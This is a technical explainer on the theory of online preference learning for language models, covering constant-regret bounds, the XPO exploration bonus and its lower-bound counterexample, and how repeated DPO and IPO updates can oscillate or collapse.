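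How fast the regret falls depends on the gap. With 1,000 comparisons, a gap of 0.047 gives a temperature-zero regret of about 0.011, roughly 70 times the regret at a gap of 0.2. This is close to the worst case for 1,000 comparisons, which shrinks only as 1/√n as the number of comparisons n grows. *Pure Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2008) reports the same two rates for simple regret in ordinary bandits, exponential for a fixed problem and 1/√n for a guarantee over all problems. Without a minimum gap, ranking the best response first would therefore have a weaker guarantee than matching the probabilities.

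### The assumptions

Kang assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, or its extension to a choice among K responses, in which the chance of choosing each one is proportional to exp(reward). The learner finds the exact best fit to all the data so far. Three further conditions concern the class of reward functions:

- **Realizability:** the class contains the true reward function.
- **Compactness:** a finite list of functions can approximate the whole class to any chosen accuracy, and the class includes its own limits. After subtracting each prompt's average reward under the reference policy, all rewards lie between −B and B.
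- **Uniform margin:** under every function in the class, the best response to almost every prompt beats all the others by at least Δ.

Compactness is a mild condition. Finite classes, linear rewards with bounded weights and many neural networks all satisfy it. The margin condition is much more demanding, because a language model can usually add a comma to its best response, and few judges would value the two versions differently. Kang defends the condition by saying that the theory concerns settings where users would notice the difference between the best response and the alternatives. Applying the theory to ordinary text would probably mean treating near-identical responses as one.

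The margin condition also rules out most classes in which the reward varies smoothly. Two reward functions that differ by less than Δ/2 on every response must rank the same response first. So if one function can be changed gradually into another without leaving the class, the top response never changes along the way, and both functions have the same best response. All linear rewards with weights in a given range form such a class, so under the margin condition they would all share a best response and the learner would have nothing to find out. The theorem is informative only for classes that fall into separate pieces, such as a finite list.

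The result may hold under a weaker assumption. Kang's proof that small changes preserve the top response uses the margin of only one of the two functions, so it should be enough for the true reward to have a margin, even if the learner searches a larger class that includes functions with ties. The constants would differ, but the compactness argument would be much the same.

### From a wrong choice to an exponentially rare one

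The proof for online training has five steps:

1. Regret is either zero or above a fixed threshold. Compactness and the margin divide the class into a finite number of groups whose members choose the same responses. Functions from different groups disagree on at least some fixed share of prompts, and each disagreement costs at least Δ.
2. A wrong choice costs likelihood. On pairs from the reference policy, a candidate's expected loss exceeds the true reward's by the average KL divergence between the true and predicted choice probabilities. This excess is zero only if the candidate matches the true reward. Compactness then gives a smallest excess g, greater than zero, for all candidates with positive regret.
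3. Online data preserve part of the excess. The current policy gives every response at least exp(−2ηB) times its reference probability, so the excess on a set of K sampled responses is at least γ = g · exp(−2ηBK).
4. Errors become exponentially rare. The learner can prefer a candidate with positive regret only if the observed losses are misleading by an amount of order γ. After t rounds, the probability of this is at most 2N · exp(−ct), where N is the number of functions needed to approximate the class to within γ/32 and

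   c = γ²/(128 · (log K + 2B)²).

5. Adding up these probabilities gives a finite total, even over infinitely many rounds.

If Δ_max is the largest regret possible on any prompt, the expected total is at most

Δ_max · (1 + log(2N)/c + 1/(exp(c) − 1)),

with log(2N)/c rounded up. The horizon T does not appear, whereas the bound of Wu and colleagues on KL-regularised regret grows with log T. Under exact optimisation over the matching policies, online DPO has the same bound.

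Offline training on pairs from the reference policy doesn't need step 3, so γ equals g. The expected regret after n comparisons is at most 2 · Δ_max · N · exp(−cn). Reducing this bound tenfold takes about 2.3/c more comparisons, whereas reducing a bound of order 1/n tenfold would take ten times as many comparisons in total.

### How large the constants are

Suppose K = 2 (pairs), η = 1, B = 1 and the smallest excess loss g is 0.1. Then γ is about 0.0018 and 1/c is about 280 million rounds. With 1,000 reward functions in the class, the bound on total regret is roughly 2.4 billion times the largest possible loss in a round. In Kang's simulation, cumulative regret levelled off after about 100 rounds.

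Most of this discrepancy comes from the method of proof. The revision contains a second theorem for judges whose choices don't fit the Bradley-Terry model. It covers a finite set of responses and a finite list of M preference functions. Instead of a reward, each response gets a score equal to its chance of beating a response from the equilibrium policy. The theorem needs no margin, because a finite list has a smallest difference between any two functions that matter.

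Its proof compares the likelihood of the true function directly with that of each rival. The probability of choosing a rival with positive regret after t rounds is at most

(M − 1) · exp(−κt), where κ = exp(−2η) · h.

Here h is the smallest average squared Hellinger distance between the true function and such a rival. Hellinger distance measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The rate is proportional to h, whereas the rate in the main theorem is proportional to the square of the loss gap.

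The same likelihood comparison works for a finite Bradley-Terry class, with exp(−4ηB) in place of exp(−2η). A loss gap of 0.1 corresponds to an h of roughly 0.025, so 1/κ would be about 2,200 rounds at η = 1 and B = 1. For 1,000 candidates, the probability bound would become useful after about 15,000 rounds, which is still far more than the simulation took but far fewer than 280 million. At η = 10, the exponential factor would again make the number enormous.

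### The simulations

Kang adapted the Bradley-Terry simulation of Wu and colleagues. Each context, standing in for a prompt, was a vector of five random numbers between 0 and 1. Each of the six possible actions had its own five features, and the reward for action a in context x was x · W · a, where W is a matrix. The learner estimated W from comparisons between an action from the current policy and one from the uniform reference policy. Kang ran the simulation 50 times for each value of η, with 200 rounds per run, and in every round measured the regret of the top-ranked action on 4,096 new contexts.

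The first version of the paper gives these results for the end of the runs:

| η | Temperature-zero regret in the final round | Cumulative temperature-zero regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00012 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 0.00006 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 0.00030 | 5.5 |

The learner had almost stopped choosing the wrong action by the end, as the theorem predicts. But the simulated regret fell slightly as η increased, even though the theorem's constant 1/c grows by a factor of about 3,000 for each unit increase in η at B = 1. At least in these runs, a weaker KL penalty did not visibly harm learning of the best action.

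The revision adds an offline simulation in which regret fell as the sample size grew. An exponential curve fitted this fall better than a 1/n curve, with an R² of 0.875 compared with 0.656. Neither fit is close, however, and the exponential curve may not hold beyond the limited range of sample sizes tested.

Kang chose an easy problem for the main online runs. The program generated random problems until it found one, the 47th, in which the gap between the best and second-best actions was at least 0.2 in all 20,000 test contexts. Rewards change smoothly with the context, so if different actions are best in different contexts, there will usually be near-ties in some contexts in between. The selected problem had no near-ties in the test contexts, so the same action was probably best almost everywhere, and the learner mainly had to identify one action out of six. Another set of runs, with a smallest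 gap of 0.02, also levelled off.

The theorem does not strictly apply to any of these runs. The learner could choose any matrix with entries between 0 and 1, including the zero matrix, which makes all six actions tie. The fitted class therefore violates the margin condition, as Kang acknowledges. The true reward also violates it, because all rewards shrink towards zero as the numbers in the context do. That violation is harmless, since halving all the numbers in a context halves the rewards without changing their order. The simulation suggests that the result can hold even when some of its assumptions fail, as we would expect if only the true reward needs a clear best action.

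The plots also include online DPO curves identical to the RLHF curves, but these reuse the RLHF data, so they illustrate the equivalence without testing it. Kang did no experiments with language models and does not claim that the bounds predict how large training runs behave.

### What the revision changed

In the first version, Kang attributed the logarithmic growth found by Wu and colleagues entirely to randomisation. On this account, the learner had already found the best action and kept accumulating regret only because the KL penalty made its policy random.

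That explanation was mistaken. The benchmark for KL-regularised regret is itself a random policy, so randomness alone causes no regret. Once the learner has found the best action, the remaining regret comes from errors in its reward estimates for the other actions, which still distort the policy's probabilities.

The revised paper explicitly describes the two measures as different learning targets, one being to identify the best response and the other to recover the full policy. It no longer treats the difference between them as an unavoidable loss caused by randomness. The constant-regret theorem did not depend on that earlier interpretation.

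### Why this does not explain the online advantage

The result also applies to offline training, where the guarantee is stronger. With g = 0.1, B = 1 and K = 2, 1/c is about 93,000 comparisons offline and 280 million online at η = 1. The offline constant does not depend on η, because the data come from the reference policy and the KL penalty does not change which response has the highest learned reward.

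This doesn't mean that offline training learns faster, because the online proof assumes the worst case, in which the current policy makes every informative comparison as rare as the bounded ratio allows. Kim and colleagues attribute the online advantage to policies that make such comparisons more common, which the proof doesn't account for.

The coverage problem still affects Kang's theorem through the constant g. When the reference policy produces the good one of two responses only 1% of the time, useful pairs are about 25 times rarer than with equal probabilities, so g is about 25 times smaller. Since c depends on the square of g, the offline bound requires more than 600 times as many comparisons. Exponential decay can therefore be very slow when the reference policy rarely produces the best response.

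Temperature-zero regret also differs from the measure used in most experiments on online DPO. Tang, Swamy and others judged responses sampled from the trained policy, and deployed models usually sample their answers too. A policy with no temperature-zero regret can still do badly when its responses are sampled. In the three-response example, even the exact optimal policy produces the best response only 34% of the time.

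Setting the sampling temperature to zero would not remove this difference, despite the name of the measure. At that setting, the model always picks the most probable next token, and the probabilities still reflect the reference policy's preferences. In the example, B is the most probable response, but C has the highest reward. Finding C with a model trained by DPO would require comparing the responses' log-ratios instead of their probabilities.

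Best-of-n sampling comes closer to what Kang measures, but it searches only n responses sampled from the policy, while the theorem assumes a search over every response the reference policy could give. A wider search also increases the risk of over-optimisation, because a real reward model may rank a flawed response above all the good ones even after training on a lot of data. In the theory, realizability and the margin rule out such a persistent error.

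## A two-response problem on which online DPO fails

The guarantees of Wu, Kang and others for greedy online learning contain factors that grow exponentially as the KL penalty weakens. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) had already shown in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that online DPO cannot avoid exponential dependence on 1/β in the worst case, though better proofs might shrink the factors. Their counterexample has one prompt and two responses. The reference policy almost never produces the better response, so the learner has almost no chance to discover that it is better.

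### The lower bound

The good response has a reward of 1 and the mediocre one a reward of ½. The reference policy produces the good response with probability ε = exp(−1/(8β)). The learner chooses between only two policies, the reference policy and the optimal one. In each round it samples two responses from its current policy, then fits DPO to all the comparisons so far.

Xie and colleagues prove the following for any β below 1/(8 log 2), or about 0.18. If the number of rounds satisfies

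T ≤ ½ · exp(1/(8β)),

then with constant probability every policy the learner has produced falls short of the best KL-regularised objective by at least 1/8. The argument has four steps:

1. While the current policy is still the reference policy, both responses in a pair are the mediocre one with probability (1 − ε)², which is at least 1 − 2ε.
2. The two log-ratios in such a pair cancel, so its DPO loss is log 2 under any policy. The data cannot separate the two candidates, and the proof lets the learner keep the reference policy.
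3. The chance that every pair in the first 1/(2ε) rounds is of this kind is about 1/e, or 37%, when ε is small.
4. The reference policy scores about ½. A policy that always gave the good response would earn 1 and pay a KL penalty of β log(1/ε) = 1/8, for a score of 7/8. The shortfall is therefore about 3/8 when ε is tiny, and at least 1/8 for every permitted β.

Gradient descent would break the tie in step 2 the same way, so the failure doesn't depend on an artificially unlucky choice. A pair of identical responses has a gradient of zero, and training would therefore leave the policy where it started.

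| β | Good response under the reference policy | Good response under the optimal policy | Rounds the bound covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29% | 98% | 1.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.0004% (1 in 268,000) | almost 100% | about 134,000 |

At DPO's default of β = 0.1, the proposition covers only one comparison, which is too few to matter in practice, but its constants are loose. If the rewards are 0 and 1 and the reference policy produces the good response once in 8,100 attempts (a probability of e⁻⁹), the same argument at β = 0.1 covers about 4,000 rounds, with a shortfall of 0.13. The scale of the rewards also matters. Multiplying the rewards and β by ten leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so rewards of 5 and 10 at β = 0.1 give the same 134,000 rounds as rewards of 0.5 and 1 at β = 0.01.

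The same lower bound holds for offline DPO, because until the good response is sampled, the online learner's responses come from the reference policy, as an offline dataset's would. The improvement in coverage that Kim and colleagues describe cannot begin until the learner sees a useful comparison.

### Why logarithmic regret is still possible

The counterexample is consistent with the proof by Wu and colleagues that greedy sampling has logarithmic regret. Their bound is logarithmic in the number of rounds but exponential in η = 1/β, and the counterexample concerns only the dependence on η.

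At β = 0.01, a learner that goes 134,000 rounds without finding the good response loses about 0.375 in each, for a total regret of about 50,000. Once the good response wins a comparison, DPO can switch to the optimal policy and stop accumulating regret. Total regret therefore rises linearly for a long time and then levels off. A bound proportional to log T allows this if its constant is large enough, and here it easily is, since the leading factor in Wu's proof is about 10⁹⁰ at η = 100.

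The counterexample, which predates Wu and colleagues' paper by a year, also partly answers the question they left open. The argument applies unchanged to their algorithm while its current policy is still the reference policy. Greedy sampling therefore needs some exponential factor in the worst case, though perhaps a much smaller one than the one in the proofs.

### XPO: optimism in one extra term

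The lower bound applies to learners that wait for a new response to appear by chance, which Xie and colleagues call passive exploration. Their alternative, exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), adds one term to the DPO loss:

L_XPO(π) = [sum of the DPO losses on all pairs so far] + α · Σ log π(ỹᵢ | xᵢ).

Each ỹᵢ is a response that the reference policy generated in an earlier round, and α sets the strength of the bonus. Because training minimises the loss, the new term shifts probability from typical reference responses to other responses.

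This looks like a crude demand for novelty, but it amounts to optimism. Every policy π is optimal for some implied reward r̂, so

log π(ỹ | x) = log π_ref(ỹ | x) + η · [r̂(x, ỹ) − V(x)],

where V(x) = β log Z(x) is the highest KL-regularised objective that anyone could achieve if r̂ were the true reward. Comparisons don't determine the overall level of the rewards, so we can set the average of r̂ over reference responses to zero. The average of log π(ỹ | x) is then a constant minus η · V(x). Making it smaller means making V(x) larger. Among reward functions that fit the comparisons about equally well, XPO therefore prefers the one that promises the highest value.

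In the two-response problem, both candidate policies fit a pair of mediocre responses equally well. At β = 0.01, the optimal policy's implied reward is 0.375 higher than the reference policy's, so any positive α breaks the tie in favour of the optimal policy. XPO tries the good response in the second round instead of after 134,000 rounds. If that response loses its first comparison by chance, the learner may go back to the reference policy, but the bonus grows with every round and eventually outweighs one unlucky label.

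XPO also draws one response from the current policy and the other from the reference policy, because Xie and colleagues found that drawing both from the current policy can make exploration fail. Suppose the rare response were the worse one. With both responses drawn from the current policy, an optimistic learner would switch to the rare response and then compare it only with itself, so no label could correct the mistake. With a reference response in each pair, the rare response would soon lose often enough for the learner to abandon it.

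### What XPO guarantees

XPO's guarantee replaces coverage by the reference policy with a quantity called coverability. For a class of policies Π, this is

C_cov(Π) = the minimum over μ of the largest value of π(y | x)/μ(y | x),

where μ can be any sampling distribution and the largest value is over every policy in Π and every response. It measures how well the best possible dataset could cover the class, whether or not the reference policy could produce that dataset. With two responses it is at most 2, because a uniform μ gives each a probability of one half. Measured from the reference policy, the corresponding ratio at β = 0.01 is about 268,000.

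If the class contains the optimal policy, then after T rounds the best of XPO's policies falls short of the optimum by at most about

(V_max + R_max) · exp(2R_max) · √(C_cov(Π) · log(|Π|T/δ) · log² T / T).

Rewards lie between 0 and R_max, and V_max limits the size of β log(π/π_ref). The bound has no factor of exp(1/β), but C_cov(Π) could still be enormous if there are very many unrelated responses.

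The required number of comparisons does grow exponentially with the range of the rewards. Since the shortfall falls as 1/√T, that number contains a factor of exp(4R_max), which is about 55 for a range of 1 and 485 million for a range of 5. In its later version, *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the Bradley-Terry model itself and notes that all earlier guarantees for that model have the same weakness. A response whose reward is higher by 5 wins 99.3% of the time, and a few labels are hardly enough to distinguish that gap from a gap of 6.

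The choice of opponent affects how often such lopsided comparisons occur. As the policy improves, its responses beat the reference policy's by larger and larger margins. Comparing them with recent responses would keep the gaps smaller. XPO's theory allows the opponent to come from a random earlier policy, but the published bound still contains the exponential factor.

### Related exploration bonuses

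Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024) independently reached almost the same method in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*. Their algorithm, VPO, chooses the reward function by its fit to the labels plus a bonus for the highest value a policy could achieve under it. To fix the level of the rewards, VPO sets their average to zero under a chosen calibration policy. If the calibration policy is the reference policy, the bonus has the same form as XPO's. Reversing the sign of the bonus gives a pessimistic method for offline training.

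VPO samples both responses from the current policy, and its guarantee is weaker. For rewards that are linear in d features, with weights of length at most C, its regret bound is of order exp(2C + C/β) · √(κdT), where κ is the largest probability ratio between the calibration and reference policies. At C = 1, the exponential factor is about 163,000 for β = 0.1 and 2 × 10⁴⁴ for β = 0.01. The theorem therefore does not show that VPO avoids the problem that makes online DPO fail.

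In simulations with 10 and 50 possible responses, VPO with a well-chosen bonus had slightly higher regret than greedy learning for the first 100 rounds and lower regret in the long run. They used β = 1 and β = 5, where the penalty is strong and the exponential factor in the lower bound is close to 1. The simulations therefore do not test the worst case, but they show that optimism can help outside it.

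A third method from the same month, self-exploring language models, also adds an optimistic term to DPO. Cen and colleagues interpret it as VPO with a different calibration policy. The paper that introduced the method tests it on language models but does not prove how many comparisons it needs.

### How much the bonus adds in language models

The 2024 version of the XPO paper compares XPO with online DPO. Both methods started from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and trained for three rounds with β = 0.1. In each round, the current model wrote two responses to each prompt in a large batch, and a preference model labelled them. The table gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, the Arena-Hard score and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

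| Training | AlpacaEval, DPO | AlpacaEval, XPO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, XPO | GSM8K, DPO | GSM8K, XPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1 | 9.1 | 9.4 | 9.4 | 73.5 | 73.5 |
| Round 1 | 23.3 | 22.1 | 19.2 | 18.7 | 77.8 | 76.6 |
| Round 2 | 23.7 | 24.7 | 20.1 | 23.2 | 72.1 | 75.5 |
| Round 3 | 27.3 | 29.4 | 24.9 | 27.2 | 72.9 | 76.0 |

After three rounds, XPO scored about 2 points higher than plain online DPO on each chat benchmark and 3 points higher on GSM8K. Online DPO had already raised the chat scores by 18 and 15.5 points, so the bonus accounts for a small part of the total gain. It may account for none of it, because Xie and colleagues warn that win rates can differ by 3 to 4 points between random seeds. On four other reasoning and knowledge tests, XPO scored 0.3 to 2.1 points below DPO.

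The experiment also departs from the theory. It sampled both responses from the current policy, which can make optimistic exploration fail. The bonus was tiny in the first two rounds (α = 0.00001, then half that) and zero in the third, so any advantage in the third round must have carried over from the earlier ones.

A simpler kind of exploration did about as well. Another model was trained in a similar way, but on pairs made from the best and worst of eight responses. It reached 31.7% on AlpacaEval, 23.1 on Arena-Hard and 78.6% on GSM8K, but its training required four times as many generated responses. Sampling eight responses instead of two raises the chance of seeing a response that has a 1% probability from 2% to about 8%, without adding a bonus to the loss.

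The 2025 version describes its focus as purely theoretical. Cen and colleagues also report better results than their baselines in online summarisation, but neither paper shows that a language model was stuck without deliberate exploration.

### Cheap samples and expensive labels

The two-response counterexample counts every comparison the learner makes, including those between identical responses, which nobody would ask a judge to label. A sensible learner would discard those pairs and keep sampling. It would still draw about 268,000 responses at β = 0.01 before finding the good one, but it would need only a few labels.

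Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, turn this distinction between samples and labels into a theory of the base model, their name for the reference policy. They assume that the optimal policy belongs to the linear softmax family that Kim and colleagues use. Let C be the largest ratio of the optimal policy's probabilities to the base model's. They prove that an algorithm must either request labels for a sizeable share of all possible responses or, if there are enough features, draw at least on the order of

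min(exp(1/(2β)), C)

samples. The reason is that one response is hidden among many. A learner can look for it by sampling from the base model about C times, or by trying policies that point in different directions of the feature space, whose number grows exponentially with the number of features.

Optimism can therefore reduce the number of labels needed, but it still requires a good base model. In theory, XPO avoids the need for the extra labels, but its bonus makes the loss non-convex, so gradient descent may not find the minimum that the theorem assumes. Foster and colleagues also prove that, even when the base model has good coverage, no method can in general be efficient in both labels and computing time if it changes only the training loss and always samples from policies in the chosen family.

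Their own algorithm, SpannerSampling, spends extra computation on sampling instead:

1. Draw many pairs of responses from the base model.
2. Request labels only for pairs whose features differ in a direction that the labelled pairs do not yet cover.
3. Fit a reward function to the labels.
4. Draw one response from the base model. Draw another by generating many candidates from the base model and accepting them more often when their estimated reward is high, ignoring estimates that are too uncertain.
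5. Label the new pair, refit the reward and return to step 4.

The number of labels depends on the number of features, the reward range, β and the target accuracy, but not on C. The number of samples grows in proportion to C. Even after training, generating one answer takes about C samples from the base model, because the algorithm does not store the result in new weights.

Exploring one token at a time could reduce the number of samples needed. If each of 50 tokens in a good response has to become twice as likely, the whole response has to become 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, times as likely. Foster and colleagues prove that token-level coverage can be enough when the optimal policy has a suitable token-by-token form and the learner can restart from unfinished responses.

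### How often the worst case arises

The KL penalty limits how much a very rare response can matter. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, if the reference policy produces the only good response less than once in about 22,000 attempts, even the optimal policy produces it less than half the time. Missing that response lowers the KL-regularised objective only slightly. A response at this threshold would appear in a pair after about 11,000 comparisons. Foster and colleagues note that when the reward range is smaller than β, plain online DPO already uses labels efficiently.

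Pretrained models can also give a good answer in many ways. Any particular 50-token response may have a tiny probability, but if the model can generalise from one good response to another, the relevant quantity is closer to the combined probability of all good responses. Even if that is only 0.1%, about one pair in 500 compares a good response with a worse one. Ordinary training runs contain tens of thousands of pairs, so online DPO still gets useful comparisons.

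Foster and colleagues cite several studies of repeated sampling as evidence that existing models have favourable coverage on tasks of interest. The Meta experiments give a rough measure of coverage for mathematics. The starting model already solved almost half of the MATH500 problems, so it was very far from the one-in-268,000 case.

An average success rate can hide prompts on which the model never succeeds. Meta's learner skipped problems whose sampled answers were all wrong, so it could improve on them only by generalising from other problems. The counterexample is realistic for such prompts, and it becomes more relevant as developers give models tasks they can barely do. Xie and colleagues have such tasks in mind when they argue that a model is unlikely to write a novel and correct proof by chance.

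Even then, instead of adding a bonus to the loss, developers can first train on responses from other models, which makes good answers more common before online sampling begins. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, Zephyr finished about 14 points higher when its first round used an outside dataset instead of its own responses. That is much more than the 2 points XPO added to online DPO, although the two studies used different models and starting points.

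## When repeated online updates oscillate or collapse

In Xie and colleagues' counterexample, online DPO fails because its policy never changes. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study failures in which the policy keeps changing. Each round's policy generates the responses for the next round and may also replace the reference policy. Over repeated updates, the policy can then cycle between responses or concentrate on a single one. Kim and colleagues' convergence theorem avoids both problems by assuming the Bradley-Terry model and a fixed reference policy.

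### How sampling changes the optimum

The analysis covers one prompt with K possible responses. Let P_ij be the probability that response i beats response j, and let μ_j be the share of j among the sampled responses. In this notation, IPO's solution is

π(i) ∝ π_ref(i) · exp(η w_i), where w_i = Σ_j P_ij μ_j.

The quantity w_i is response i's average chance of beating a sampled response, so the optimum changes with μ.

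DPO has no such formula, but its solution satisfies a similar condition: the fitted rewards must predict the correct average win rate for every response against μ. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues showed that DPO's target doesn't depend on μ if the Bradley-Terry model holds. Chen and colleagues prove the converse, that the Bradley-Terry model must hold if the target never depends on μ. A solution that is the same for every μ must be the same when nearly all the samples are i or j, and in that case it has to reproduce P_ij exactly. This applies to every pair, so the preferences must follow the Bradley-Terry model.

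In the earlier example, judges prefer A to B 80% of the time, B to C 80%, and A to C only 85%. If B rarely appears in the data, DPO fits the direct comparison between A and C, which gives a reward gap of 1.73. If most samples are B, the useful pairs mostly compare B with A or C, and the implied gap between A and C is 2.77. At η = 1 with a uniform reference, the policy makes A 5.7 times as likely as C when B is rare and 16 times as likely when most samples are B. More data of the same kind would not remove the difference.

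### When a universally preferred response comes second

Suppose response 1 beats responses 2 and 3 with probability 58.3% each, while response 2 beats response 3 with probability 91.7%. Response 1 beats both alternatives more often than not, but under uniform sampling its average win rate is 55.6%, compared with 61.1% for response 2, because response 2 beats response 3 by a large margin. At η = 10 with a uniform reference, IPO gives the three responses probabilities of 35%, 61% and 4%.

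Chen and colleagues prove that every fixed sampling distribution fails in this way for some set of preferences. But whenever one response beats each of the others more than half the time, some sampling distribution ranks it first. Sampling that response almost every time is enough, because its win rate against itself is 50% and every other response's win rate against it is lower.

In the example, response 1 ranks first whenever response 3 makes up less than 20% of the samples. The IPO policy already produces response 3 less often than that. If the next round samples from this policy and keeps the uniform reference, response 1 rises to 65% and response 2 falls to 33%. Fresh samples can therefore correct a ranking error that offline IPO would keep no matter how many labels it had.

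Suitable sampling also helps when no single response beats all the others. There is still a smallest group of responses that each beat every response outside the group, and some sampling distribution will always lead to that group being ranked above the rest. But sometimes no sampling distribution gets the whole ranking right, even if the preferences contain no cycles.

These errors disappear when preferences are strongly transitive. This means that if response A is preferred to B, and B to C, then A beats C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. The Bradley-Terry model has this property. Under this condition, IPO preserves the order of the responses under any sampling, though the gaps between their probabilities still vary with the sampling.

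### Sampling mostly good responses

Suppose the Bradley-Terry model holds and a prompt has 100 possible responses: a good one with reward 1, a decent one with reward 0, and 98 poor ones with reward −5. Under uniform sampling, the good and decent responses both win almost every comparison, and their average win rates differ by only 0.009. If all the samples come from the top two, the difference is 0.231. At η = 10 with a uniform reference, IPO makes the good response 1.09 times as likely as the decent one in the first case and 10 times as likely in the second.

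Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a small group of good responses and a long tail of poor ones. Shifting sampling towards higher-ranked responses widens the gaps within the good group, so the policy distinguishes good responses better but produces less varied ones.

The DPO result is weaker. Small shifts towards uniform sampling, or towards the worst response, reduce a weighted average of the gaps, up to an error term. Under the Bradley-Terry model, no shift has any effect.

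### The iterated update

Two numbers between 0 and 1 describe how one round affects the next:

- λ is the share of on-policy samples. The remaining samples come from a fixed distribution π_0.
- α sets how far the reference policy moves. In round t it is proportional to π_t^α · π_ref^(1−α), where π_ref is the original reference.

For IPO the update is

log π_{t+1}(i) = α log π_t(i) + (1 − α) log π_ref(i) + η w_i + constant,

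with w_i computed from round t's samples. The reference stays fixed at α = 0. At α = 1 the latest policy replaces it every round, as in Meta's online maths runs.

Consider two responses, the first preferred 70% of the time, with η = 1 and a uniform reference. The first response's average win rate is 0.2 higher against any mix of opponents, so λ has no effect. The gap in log-probability follows

next gap = α × current gap + 0.2.

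| α | Gap after 1 round | Gap after 50 rounds | First response's probability after 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.99 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 10 | 0.99995 |

For α below 1, the gap approaches 0.2/(1 − α), the same value as with a fixed reference and η replaced by η/(1 − α). Setting α to 0.9 therefore has the same eventual effect as weakening the KL penalty tenfold. DPO concentrates faster here because each round adds 0.85, the log-odds of 70%, to the gap. With α = 1, its gap passes 10 after 12 rounds.

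### How refreshing the reference causes collapse

Chen and colleagues prove that the same thing happens with more responses, if preferences are strongly transitive and no two adjacent responses in the ranking are equivalent. At α = 1, the best response's probability tends to 1 and the policy's entropy tends to 0, where entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability across responses.

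With α below 1, every response keeps some probability, but the policy can still become very concentrated. Suppose the reference is uniform and each response's average win rate always exceeds the next one's by at least δ. With repeated updates, the gap in log-probability between neighbouring responses then approaches or exceeds ηδ/(1 − α). With η = 10, δ = 0.05 and α = 0.9, this bound is 5, and the best response ends up with a probability of more than 99%.

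The published bound also contains a factor of λ, which does not follow from the researchers' update rule. They warn that more on-policy sampling makes collapse worse, but λ has no effect in the two-response example, and a higher λ slightly increased the final entropy in their simulations. Refreshing the reference is the more important cause of long-run collapse.

They also argue that a more diverse original reference cannot prevent concentration because its influence fades. Its influence does become negligible at α = 1, but when α is below 1, the original reference's log-ratios remain at full strength in the limit, alongside the preference term.

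Once the KL penalty has effectively disappeared, always giving the highest-reward response maximises the expected reward, so collapse is not always a failure. It does harm when users need varied answers or when the response the judge scores highest is wrong.

### Cyclic preferences and oscillation

Strong transitivity fails badly when preferences form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose response 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1, each with probability 1/2 + a. With a uniform reference and a uniform fixed data source, giving each response a third of the probability is a fixed point of the update. Chen and colleagues show that it is unstable when

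α² + η²λ²a²/3 > 1.

When the fixed point is unstable, nearby policies spiral away from it and keep oscillating. With 70% preferences (a = 0.2), a fixed reference and fully on-policy sampling, this happens when η exceeds 8.7. Taking half the samples from the fixed source raises the threshold to 17.3, while setting α to 0.9 under fully on-policy sampling lowers it to 3.8. At α = 1, the fixed point is unstable at every η as long as some samples are on-policy.

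For example, the policy cycles with η = 20, a fixed reference, fully on-policy sampling and starting probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. After four rounds, response 1 has a probability of 96%. Most opponents are now response 1, so response 3 has the best average win rate and rises to 97% in the next round. Response 2 then rises to 98%, and after that response 1 becomes the most likely again.

DPO has the same condition with 4η in place of η, because under the logistic function a small difference in win rate near even odds corresponds to a reward gap four times as large. Its threshold in the first case is therefore about 2.2, well below DPO's default of η = 10.

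The model assumes that every round finds the exact optimum, but shorter rounds can prevent the oscillation. If each round in the η = 20 example made only 30% of the full change in log-probabilities, policies near the fixed point would spiral towards it. At α = 1, smaller steps would only slow the outward spiral. Wu and colleagues avoid the problem by computing the equilibrium for the estimated preferences in every round instead of responding to the latest policy.

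### When the updates converge

For any preferences, the IPO updates converge to a single policy from every starting point if

α + (ηλ/2) · ‖P − ½‖ < 1,

where ‖P − ½‖ is the spectral norm of the preference matrix after subtracting one half from every entry. It measures the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Under this condition, each update brings any two policies closer together in log-probability.

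In the cyclic example with a fixed reference and fully on-policy sampling, the condition guarantees convergence for η below 5.8. For η between 5.8 and 8.7, neither theorem determines what happens from every starting point.

The guarantee is of little use for text. Without further structure in the preferences, it requires α + ηλ(K − 1)/4 < 1. With a thousand possible responses, a fixed reference and fully on-policy sampling, η would have to be below about 0.004. DPO's condition is stricter still, requiring η below about 0.008 at best even with only four responses, a fixed reference and half the samples from a uniform source. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so training can be stable well outside them.

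### Simulations with human ratings

The team tested the dynamics on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored about 35,000 responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They took four responses to each prompt and, for every pair, picked one of the five qualities at random. They then used the logistic function to convert the difference in scores on that quality into a preference probability.

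This produced 7,497 preference matrices, of which 4,924 were strongly transitive and 118 contained cycles. The team excluded the rest. Nobody observed a judge with these cyclic preferences, and the cycles are partly artificial, since the comparison between A and B might concern correctness while the one between B and C concerned verbosity.

They then applied the IPO formula for 3,000 rounds, without training a language model. On the cyclic matrices, oscillations generally grew with α and with the product ηλ, though their size varied greatly. On one of these matrices, oscillations occurred at α = 0.9 with ηλ = 0.4 and at α = 0.45 with ηλ = 8. On the strongly transitive matrices, large values of α and η drove the entropy close to zero.

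In the DPO simulations, η affected entropy most strongly and α affected it less. Oscillations grew with η and λ but depended little on α. When the team estimated one matrix of each type from only five comparisons per pair, they still saw convergence, collapse and oscillation, but DPO was sensitive to the noise.

Other work suggests that cycles also occur in practice. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found inconsistent preferences in all four groups of models it compared, from those similar in strength to those very different. According to *ELSPR* (2025), even GPT-4 is significantly inconsistent as a judge, and earlier attempts to fix this with six prompt templates had limited success.

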